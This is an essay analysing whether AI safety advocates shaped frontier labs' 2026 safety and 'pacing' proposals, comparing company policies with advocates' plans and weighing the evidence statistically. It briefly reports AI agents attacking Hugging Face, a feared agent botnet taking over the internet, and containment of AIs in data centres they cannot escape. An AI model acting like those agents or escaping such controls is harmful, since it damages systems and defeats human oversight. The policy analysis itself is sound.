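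In 2025, Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. This information was meant to help legislators write narrower and better rules later. Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in 2026, a similar law in Illinois.

By June 2026 he thought that transparency was no longer enough. His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly two months earlier because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. He wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models as it regulates aeroplanes. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse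 the release of a model that failed. He added that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that stricter measures might then be necessary, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

Three months later Amodei asked for pacing. He said in September that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

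He also said that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks that even an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

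This account fits his 2017 doubts about delay. Someone who expected the hardest problems to become solvable only near the end should become more interested in delay as models approach the dangerous kind, even if no advocate ever speaks to him.

It fits less well with what he wrote in January 2026, when he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies slowed down. Neither of his September reasons addresses that objection. Faster research and a frightening incident make extra time more valuable, but they don't make China any more likely to cooperate. In September he tried to get around this difficulty by proposing to start with companies in democracies and protect America's lead. Still, the employees' letter in July may have persuaded him that coordination had become more realistic. It had supporters at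 several rival companies, and he linked to it when he named his goal, "pacing the frontier". Two outside nonprofits had supported the letter, so advocates may have affected his view of what was possible even if they did not affect his view of the danger.

Amodei's account of his own motives deserves only limited trust by itself. An executive would rather say that he followed the evidence than that a campaign group persuaded him or that his investors liked the idea. People also often don't know what changed their minds. In the June essay, Amodei thanks several outsiders for comments on drafts, including Nick Beckstead, who used to run Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Amodei may not remember which of his sentences came from whom.

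Amodei's account is still useful because other people can check parts of it, including whether the events he cites came before the proposals they are meant to explain. The dates fit his account. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before he asked for mandatory testing, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack before he asked for pacing. Anthropic's June report came before the attack, but it was about the faster research that he also cites. He also admits that Anthropic had similar though less severe incidents, which does not flatter his company.

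This order of events doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded him. An executive who had wanted regulation for years, for whatever reason, might also wait for an alarming incident before proposing it.

### Influence in reverse

Williams is concerned with what has happened to the advocates' own views, which the first two explanations do not address. Williams thinks effective altruism has become too close to AI companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to stop the industry. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

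Financial and staff ties could have this effect without anyone giving an order. When Anthropic's shares rise, early investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn probably have more to give away. A charity that hopes for some of that money has a reason to avoid recommending anything that would ruin the company, and so does a young researcher who hopes to work there. Advocates in this position might propose evaluators and thresholds because the companies would accept them. A company could then adopt the advocates' plan quite easily because it had indirectly influenced what the plan contained.

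Some people in the movement warned of the danger years ago. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a commenter on Akash's EA Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* suggested that effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Another commenter thought the AI safety community had itself created the race to build very capable AI.

A dispute from November 2026 illustrates the worry. Some people think that employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign immediately and warn the media and governments. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep another plan available, in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their most dangerous models at the last possible moment.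 In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied that this plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic plan to build powerful AI first. Buterin, who had admired Alexander since he was a teenager, felt that Alexander was abandoning his own earlier ideas about morality.

If Buterin is right, Alexander, who is sympathetic to the advocates, now defends something close to a company's business plan. That doesn't show that the industry changed his mind, since he might have reached the same view by thinking about what happens if only the careful companies stop. But he also supplied the best-known defence of the companies' sincerity, which is a reason not to treat him as a neutral judge of it.

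The main difficulty for Williams's argument is that people choose their ties to the industry. Somebody who thinks careful companies can make AI safe will be happy to invest in or work for one, and somebody who thinks all of them should stop will not. So we would find moderate views among people with ties even if the ties had never changed anyone's opinion. Karnofsky, for example, was already arguing against MIRI's approach in 2013, long before Anthropic existed. To show influence, one would need to find advocates whose views softened after they acquired the tie.

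The argument also applies to only some of the advocates. MIRI still wants an international halt, and Lifland and Häggström criticised Amodei's November essay for doing too little. The argument doesn't explain why the companies changed course in 2026 either, since an industry that had got its critics to ask for less would have had less reason to slow down. At most it explains why some advocates' proposals were mild enough for a company to accept.

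### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations, including the advocates' influence, predict that company plans and advocates' plans will look somewhat alike, but they differ in what else we should find.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Advocates' influence | Companies adopt details that neither the evidence nor their profits required, such as an advocate's unusual design or number, after contact with that advocate |
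| Commercial advantage | A company's support for a rule depends on what the rule costs it compared with its rivals, even when the danger is the same |
| Shared evidence | People with no stake in the companies and no contact with advocates change their minds soon after the same findings, and change back if the findings turn out to be wrong |
| Influence in reverse | A company's version of a proposal comes first, and advocates move towards it after they gain money or jobs from the industry |

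More than one explanation can be true of the same policy. New evidence could have convinced Amodei to act in September, an advocate could have supplied the idea of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic could have decided how much power to give those evaluators based on its own interests.

Some of the most striking facts about 2026 don't help much in choosing between the explanations. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed slower development within nine hours. A cartel might behave like this, and so might rivals frightened by the same incident. Nine hours was also enough time to read Amodei's essay and respond to it.

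The timing on November 30 is a little more suspicious, because Altman and Brockman probably didn't write their whole statement in the few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They may have known that the essay was coming, or both companies may have picked the date because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. OpenAI had told reporters in September that it had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Contact of that kind would show that the companies coordinated with each other, but it wouldn't show that they coordinated with advocates.

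The Hugging Face attack also changed minds outside Anthropic, including Altman's and Mowshowitz's, which is one clear success for the shared-evidence explanation. But many people saw the same evidence and were unmoved. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears were "becoming a panic", nearly three weeks after METR published its investigation. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa looked at Anthropic's figures on AI-written code and told Scientific American that he didn't really see the cause for concern. How frightening someone finds this evidence depends a good deal on what they already believed about AI, and Amodei had been arguing about those beliefs with advocates since 2013.

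## How closely company strategies match the earlier proposals

All of these explanations predict some resemblance between the companies' plans and the advocates' plans, but not how much. To find out, we have to read the plans side by side. The comparison is complicated because the advocates have written at least five plans, which recommend different things and in places contradict each other.

### What the advocates proposed

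Karnofsky called his 2023 list a "playbook" because he thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without a plan. One of its four measures was alignment research, and he hoped AIs would do much of it once they were roughly as capable as people and still safe to use. Another was standards and monitoring, such as a rule for any AI that seems able to copy itself and survive on its own. A company could not release such a model, or train a much larger one, until outside experts had tested its security and it had explained publicly why it believed the model was aligned. He expected the first standards to be voluntary and easy to get around. But he thought that once several leading laboratories had signed up, the others would look odd for refusing, and governments could later copy the rules and hire the people who ran them.

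He also wanted a successful AI laboratory that worried much more about alignment than its rivals. It could earn money for safety research and set practices for others to copy. If it got several months ahead, it could use the lead to have AIs work on alignment. He thought it could avoid speeding up the field much if it never released anything more advanced than its competitors had. He called this the trickiest measure on the list, because an AI laboratory can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders struggle to tell whether its leaders deserve their trust. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned a lot of shares in Anthropic. The last measure was information security, ideally good enough to make it hard for a foreign government to steal a finished model.

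Karnofsky did not think he was describing a consensus. By his account, people working on existential risk gave little attention to standards or security, and many assumed a careful laboratory would do more harm than good.

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was more demanding. The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories wanted work on making existing systems safer and more accurate to continue, and they did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

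Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The authors think the countries could find 98.5% of the existing chips. They would then move the chips to data centres that both sides inspect. Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could see what the other's chips were doing. Companies would keep training models, but only up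 to a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the limit at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would then put huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment, inside data centres that the AIs could not escape.

The authors also worry about going too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either country might also use its hidden 1.5% of chips to train a dangerous military AI, which the authors calculate would take more than a decade. They chose a date around 2040 partly to finish before either happened.

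Plan S, a draft international agreement that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, is stricter than Plan A. Plan A has a schedule for building more capable models under supervision, whereas Plan S would stop building them until it was safe to continue. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and tracks chips to detect violations. People could keep using today's AI.

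Plan C is for a world with no such agreement. Under it, the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Alexander defended this plan against calls for employees to resign. In Vitalik Buterin's summary, these companies agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. If only one of them remains, it pauses alone.

Alexander does not think Plan C is ideal. In his reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

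The plan letters can be confusing because they come from more than one list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reads Alexander as using "Plan A" for any plan that aims at a global pause, including Plan S, and "Plan C" for everything else. Buterin's narrower version of Plan C is more useful here, because almost any company's strategy would fit "everything else".

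### What the companies propose

The oldest company documents are the frontier safety policies. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

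Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights at each one. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to do less if their rivals don't take similar precautions.

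Amodei's 2026 proposals go much further than these policies. His September plan began with embedded evaluators, moved on to agreements between companies in democracies on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and ended with global coordination. He warned that the agreements between companies would sometimes be legally difficult without the government's help.

In November Amodei added five principles for legislation:

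- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Amodei suggests a compulsory waiting period, a longer version of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.
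- **Pacing.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Amodei says the White House has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry in an accord on superintelligence.

Altman's September proposals were less detailed. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that he promised to slow down without waiting for Congress and distinguished pacing from stopping. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he warned that people might lose control of powerful systems or that a few groups might gain most of the power, and he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the new focus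 on safety to have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile if it maintained confidence in American companies. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development was "walking a narrow middle path".

OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence was more unusual. Landymore reports that Altman wanted the limits to depend partly on people and said the limits could rise as human capabilities grew. OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

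Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly backed Amodei's September call (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). He has also suggested an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. But an endorsement is much less specific than a plan, so any grade for Google DeepMind is less certain than the grades for the other two companies.

### The comparison

The table below compares the first five items with Karnofsky's playbook and the last two with the AI Futures Project's proposals, because Karnofsky's list did not include a pause or a treaty. "Match" means the company has adopted or publicly proposed the main thing the advocates wanted. "Partial" means an important piece is missing, and "conflict" means the company rejects the measure or intends the opposite. The grades are based on what companies propose, whether or not they have kept to it.

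| What the advocates wanted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds:** dangerous models need proven safeguards before release or further scaling | Match: its policy ties safeguards to capabilities, and Amodei wants a law that does the same | Match: its framework has two thresholds, and it now proposes limits for superintelligence too | Match: its critical capability levels trigger extra precautions |
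| **Outside evaluation:** independent experts check safety and security | Match: embedded evaluators have started work, and Amodei wants compulsory testing | Partial: Altman backs independent auditors, but OpenAI has not said who would check its new limits | Partial: Hassabis backed a plan that includes evaluators, but under the framework the company makes the decisions |
| **A careful lab at the front:** a leading developer worries more about safety than its rivals | Match: this is Anthropic's stated strategy | Partial: it wants to lead so that it can make AI safe, but does not rely on being more careful than its rivals | Partial: it is a leading lab with a safety programme, but has no comparable strategy |
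| **AI used for alignment research:** AIs do much of the work | Match: it plans to speed up safety research with AI | Match: in 2023 it set out to build an automated alignment researcher | Partial: its published plans put more weight on AI that helps people supervise other AI |
| **Security of model weights:** even a state would find theft hard | Match: it delayed a training run largely to improve security | Match: its framework requires stronger security for High models | Match: its framework recommends security for each level |
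| **Slowing or pausing:** AI research stops as soon as possible | Conflict: it accepts slowing but rejects a pause | Conflict: it accepts slowing but thinks building smarter AI is imperative | Partial: Hassabis backed slowing, which is less than a pause |
| **International agreement:** the US and China jointly control chips and inspect each other | Partial: it wants coordination with China, but also export controls | Partial: its leaders have proposed international inspections, but not shared control of chips | Partial: Hassabis has suggested an inspectorate, but not shared control of chips |

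The three matches on thresholds are weaker than they look. Karnofsky thought that even a "squishy" standard would help, so a policy with loopholes can meet his description. OpenAI's match depends mostly on its older framework, since the company has not said where it would set its first limit on superintelligence.

Outside evaluation is a stronger match for Anthropic, because it would satisfy Lifland, who is a stricter judge than Karnofsky. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators in the form Amodei describes. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. He expects huge problems with this power, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

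Anthropic fits Karnofsky's description of a careful lab well, except that it does not hold back releases until competitors have caught up. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public was an exception. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Karnofsky wanted the lab to avoid releasing anything better than its rivals had, but his best outcome also needed it to be several months ahead. A company could do both by keeping its best models to itself, though it would probably give up a lot of revenue.

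OpenAI stated a similar aim in its 2018 charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effect on society. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This rule would suit a company that wanted a careful developer to lead, even if that developer was a competitor. Altman's 2026 proposals would limit every developer, which is a different way to protect against a careless one taking the lead.

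The companies agree with both Karnofsky and the AI Futures Project that AIs should do alignment research, but there is serious disagreement about the conditions. Under Plan A, the two governments would stop raising the limit on AI capabilities before anyone built superintelligence. They would monitor what the AIs wrote and did, and search people leaving the data centres for stolen copies of the AIs. The companies, by contrast, would use AI for safety research while also using it to build more capable models. Safety research would then have to keep up with increasingly capable models, which is a large part of what Plan A is meant to avoid.

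Weight security is the least controversial item. Landymore quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic delayed its next training run mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment.

On international agreement, the companies' positions are closer to Karnofsky's than to Plan A. Karnofsky doubted that safety standards needed a treaty, because the United States could press them on other countries with sanctions or even cyberattacks. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping it short of advanced chips, which combines persuasion with pressure. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever came nearer to Plan A in 2023, when they suggested an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems. They also thought governments might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. That limit is similar to a ceiling that rises on a schedule, although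 they had no detailed arrangement for the chips.

There are ten matches, nine partial matches and two conflicts, and Anthropic has five of the matches. But the rows are not equally important. Someone who thinks only a pause can prevent human extinction would give up the other six rows to get a pause.

### The disagreement over a pause

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

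Lifland wants the pause to come first, to gain time and to show China that the Americans are serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

Much of this dispute is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, whereas Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so if Lifland is right, American companies that slowed down on their own would lose their lead before solving the problem. If Amodei is right, they might slow down for long enough and still finish first. Lifland suspects that Amodei is counting on this, because Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in the November essay. That may be a little unfair, since global coordination was the third step of the September plan.

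Plan A and Amodei also disagree about China. Plan A argues that China might well agree to a deal, because it shares some of America's fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Amodei supports talks but insists on keeping export controls. These positions may be more compatible than they look, since if China would join because it is losing, controls that keep it behind make the deal more attractive. But the controls could also convince Chinese leaders that the Americans want to win and are only using safety as an excuse. The two policies would eventually conflict anyway, because under Plan A the two countries jointly control the chip supply.

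Amodei has personal reasons to dislike delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Alexander answers that Plan A would also deliver cures quickly. Under the plan, AIs as capable as the best human scientists would be at work in the 2030s, and he expects them to cure cancer by about 2035 if all goes well. This is a decent reply for Plan A if one accepts the forecast, but it would not help Plan S much, because under Plan S those AIs might not exist for a long time.

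How much people would give up for a pause also depends on how dangerous they think it is to continue. Kokotajlo thinks that if the present race continues, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Amodei seems much less worried. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) quotes a September interview in which Amodei put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". Neither can prove his estimate, and someone who shared Kokotajlo's view would find it hard to see why getting cures a few years earlier was worth the risk.

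Lifland and Amodei differ less if negotiations fail. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would restart American development and go as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan B, and it resembles Amodei's pacing combined with export controls. So for now they disagree mainly about whether to stop before negotiating or to continue more slowly while negotiating.

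Even then, they would slow down by different methods. Lifland likes waiting periods, though he wants longer ones than Amodei suggests. He is less keen on blocking models that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under a threshold rule, somebody has to decide whether a model has become dangerous and whether its safeguards are adequate. Lifland thinks people will inevitably dispute these decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. An inspector could enforce a cap without settling those disputes, by checking how many chips a company used for research. The criticism of threshold rules also applies to OpenAI's November proposal, since a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

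A single company could also pause without a treaty or a new law. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how this might work. The company would announce that it had stopped capabilities research, and define the pause to suit how its teams were organised. It would move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else followed. This is a good answer to the claim that pausing is infeasible, at least for a short pause. It doesn't remove the worry about authoritarian states, but a company that intended to resume would limit how much of its lead it could lose.

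Conversely, Anthropic's position in June was that it expected to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Irving doubts that a company would find such a promise easier to keep, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and to decide that the evidence was good enough when pausing would be expensive.

### How the answer depends on the advocate

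Anthropic matches all five items in Karnofsky's playbook, and neither of the other companies conflicts with any of them. But this comparison alone overstates how closely Anthropic follows the advocates' plans, because Karnofsky's is unusually favorable to AI companies. Apart from Plan C, which was meant for a world where the better plans had failed, it is the only one of the five documents that includes a successful AI company among its recommended measures.

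The match with the 2023 letter is more mixed. The companies now accept much of what its signatories wanted to do during a pause, including shared standards, outside audits and more government oversight, but they have not accepted the pause itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is less than a quarter of the six months in the letter, and it applies to only one model. OpenAI's pause in September was closer to the kind the letter proposed, because the company stopped training its most capable models, but it acted alone after an accident rather than under an agreement among all the laboratories.

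OpenAI's proposal is closer to Plan A than the company's reputation among advocates might suggest. Its limits would rise as safeguards improve, much like Plan A's ceiling, but there are two large differences. In Plan A, governments set the ceiling and enforce it by controlling the chips, while OpenAI proposed that developers agree on the limits. Plan A also has governments hold AI at the level of the best human minds until they have solved alignment, whereas OpenAI's limits concern how far superintelligence may go beyond people. OpenAI's limits might therefore begin roughly where Plan A would stop, depending on where OpenAI would put the first one.

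Plan S conflicts with all three companies on the most important point, whether to build more capable AI now, so the matches elsewhere matter much less. Thresholds, a careful lab and automated alignment research are all ways to build it with less risk, but MIRI does not want anyone to build it yet. Its researchers have examined several other paths, including a light-touch approach like today's and a national AI project run by the US government, and think all of them carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Soares argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence, including a company that sincerely believes it has to race, has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

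Plan C may best match what Anthropic does, though not what it says. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first two stages are nearly identical to Buterin's summary.

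Amodei rejects this description. He denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and he wants the law to slow every frontier company now, whereas the companies in Plan C would keep racing until the last moment. Plan C also needs a large lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend on alignment, far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for and the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

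## What a resemblance can and cannot show

Anthropic's plans match all five items in Karnofsky's playbook. This is evidence of influence only if Anthropic would have been less likely to adopt the same plans had Karnofsky never written the playbook.

### How much one match is worth

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Suppose an advocate recommends outside testing of AI models, and a developer later proposes it too. If the advocate influenced the developer, the developer might propose outside testing with probability 0.9. But outside testing is a fairly obvious idea, so a developer that had never come across the advocate might still propose it with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. These probabilities, like those in the later examples, are invented to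 show how the reasoning works.

Suppose the advocate also recommended something odd, such as locking every new model away for exactly 45 days, and the developer's plan contains the same rule. Even a developer that had read the advocate closely would probably leave this rule out, so the probability of finding it in the plan might be only 0.3 if the advocate influenced the developer. Without influence it might be 0.02, which makes the ratio 15.

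To turn a ratio into a probability, we multiply it by the starting odds. Somebody who thinks influence is half as likely as no influence starts with odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Outside testing, with a ratio of 1.5, raises the odds to 1.5 to 2, or 43%. The 45-day rule, with a ratio of 15, would raise them to 15 to 2, or 88%. So one strange detail can be much stronger evidence of influence than a sensible idea that almost everybody shares.

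The starting odds are a guess, and they greatly affect the result. A sceptic who began at 1 to 20 would reach only 43% after seeing the 45-day rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober wrote in a 2008 book that if the prior probabilities are obscure, "the same will be true of the posterior probabilities" (quoted in the review *Evidence and Evolution*, 2010). Two people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about the ratio, so it is more useful to debate the ratio.

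Biologists have a similar problem when they ask whether two species share an ancestor. Darwin noticed that whales and fish have similar bodies because both have to swim, so the similarity is almost no evidence about their ancestry. *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) calculates how strongly a shared trait supports common ancestry. If the common ancestor is very recent, the likelihood ratio is about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. A trait with a p of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.7, and one with a p of 0.02 gives 50. The ratio shrinks towards 1 as the ancestor becomes more remote, because the descendants have had more time to change. Company policies are probably a little similar, since every revision removes some traces of the first draft's sources.

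A useful trait can still be good evidence. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and biologists consider this strong evidence of common ancestry, presumably because many other codes would have worked about as well. The equivalent in a safety plan is a detail that has to take some value but could easily have taken another, such as the length of a waiting period. Even then, an exact match on 14 days would show little, because two weeks is such a natural choice.

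In one of Sober and Steel's models, shared harmful traits are better evidence of common ancestry than shared neutral ones, and neutral ones are better evidence than useful ones. Teachers use the same reasoning when they suspect copying because two pupils gave the same wrong answer. If a company's policy repeated an advocate's arithmetic mistake, that would be stronger evidence that the company borrowed from the advocate than several shared good ideas.

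### How common the features are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

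If two-thirds of companies would include a halting condition without following the advocates' plans, finding one in a particular company's policy has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5, because no probability can exceed 1. A match on accountability has a ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way about whether the company followed those plans.

METR's categories are also broad. Google DeepMind's policy covers misaligned AI, while Cohere's is about things like malware and illegal discrimination, yet both count as having safeguards and accountability. The more broadly somebody describes a feature, the more plans will have it. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls the term "pacing" vague and thinks it could cover many policies, so two people who both support pacing may agree on little else.

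METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, so we can't infer from these 12 companies what the industry would have done if no advocate had suggested anything. We can use these frequencies only to check whether a company stands out from the rest of the industry, and on most of these features Anthropic doesn't.

Several weak matches can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent matches with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to 7.6, which would raise a probability of 33% to 79%. Many features of a safety plan, however, go together. A company that sets a capability threshold needs tests to find out whether a model has passed it, and safeguards to apply when one has. Counting the threshold, the tests and the safeguards as separate matches may mean counting the same decision three times.

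### Choosing the match afterwards

A person who already knows what a company proposed can search the advocates' writings for whatever most resembles it. A match found this way is much weaker evidence that the company followed the advocates, even if the searcher is honest.

Suppose a company's plan has five features, and each appears in any given advocate's document with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance that a document contains at least four of the five is 8.7%, so a match this close would be fairly surprising if someone had named the document in advance. But with 20 independent documents, the chance that at least one contains four or more of the features is 84%. Someone who searches all 20 will therefore usually find a close match, even if no advocate influenced the company.

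Advocates have published more than 20 documents with recommendations, but many borrow from each other, so fewer are independent. With only five independent documents, the chance that at least one matches on four or more features falls to 37%. If counting partial matches raises the probability for each feature from 0.4 to 0.6, however, that chance rises to 87%, even with five documents.

The comparison with Karnofsky's playbook is open to the criticism that it is selective. Somebody who wanted to show that Anthropic follows the advocates could choose the playbook, but a comparison with MIRI's Plan S could support the opposite conclusion.

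The one good reason to single out Karnofsky's playbook is that he now works at Anthropic. Someone could have picked it for that reason without knowing how well it matches. The same goes for any document whose author demonstrably had access to the company. Without such a reason, it would be better to list all the plans, including those that match badly, before deciding what the best match shows.

### Other routes to the same plan

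Even a rare match that nobody went looking for does not by itself show that a company took an idea from an advocate. Sober and Steel's method can show that two species are related, but species can be related without one descending from the other, as whales and hippos are. Similarly, an advocate and a company might both have taken an unusual idea from a third source.

The 45-day rule shows how much this matters. The figure of 0.02 was for an uninfluenced developer that had to think of the rule by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a third document recommended the rule to both sides, and that a developer with this source would adopt it with probability 0.3, the same as one that had learned of it from the advocate. The probability without influence then rises to 0.048, and the ratio falls from 15 to about 6. Someone who started out 33% confident of influence would end at 76% instead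 of 88%, or at 48% if the chance of a shared source were 50%.

Companies and advocates often draw on the same sources. Both read METR's measurements, and both saw what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Both also know the same older institutions. In June Amodei modelled his testing proposals on aviation regulation, and in September he modelled embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Aviation is an obvious model for regulating a useful technology that sometimes kills people, so an advocate and a company that both want tests before release may only have used the same analogy.

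A common cause like this can explain only some parts of a resemblance. The Hugging Face attack gave everybody a reason to want closer monitoring of AI agents, which can explain why several people asked for it in the same summer. It doesn't explain why two plans would have a company wait the same number of days before using a new model, so matching details of that kind remain useful evidence.

Sometimes the problem alone produces the resemblance, without a third source. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs some way of checking on them, and inspections are one of the few available. Two people who had never read about AI policy might each think of inspections in an afternoon. This is the closest parallel to the whale and the fish. The more effective a measure is, the more likely different people are to discover it independently.

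The same person may also have written for both sides, as Karnofsky has. If Anthropic's next policy resembles his playbook, that may show only that he has kept his opinions. A METR employee wrote in *total research transparency would be nice* that METR's job is to prototype a transparency regime that could support something a little short of Plan A, and was especially keen on more embedded assessments. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, so the idea could have gone from METR to Anthropic or the other way, or the two could have worked it out together, and the documents would look much the same in each case.

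### Companies that copy one another

Several companies with similar plans may be little better as evidence than one, because they may have copied each other or drawn on the same source. Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in 350 societies and took the patterns in it as a sign that societies develop in a regular sequence. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from the same ancestors. If ten societies had copied a custom from a neighbour, Tylor had counted one piece of evidence eleven times.

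Galton's problem still misleads researchers. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. When nearby nations strongly resembled one another on both variables, an ordinary regression produced false positives up to 77% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. They also reanalysed 12 published cross-national correlations, and half of the estimates were compatible with no relationship.

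Frontier developers are much closer to each other than most nations are. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the heads of large AI companies adding their voices in September. They were supporting Amodei's essay of two days before, so this should count as one proposal with several endorsements rather than several companies reaching the advocates' conclusion. The same caution applies to the ten matches that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have with the advocates' plans. Ten independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 33% to 97%. But if OpenAI and Google DeepMind took their policies from Anthropic, only Anthropic's matches are evidence of the advocates' influence.

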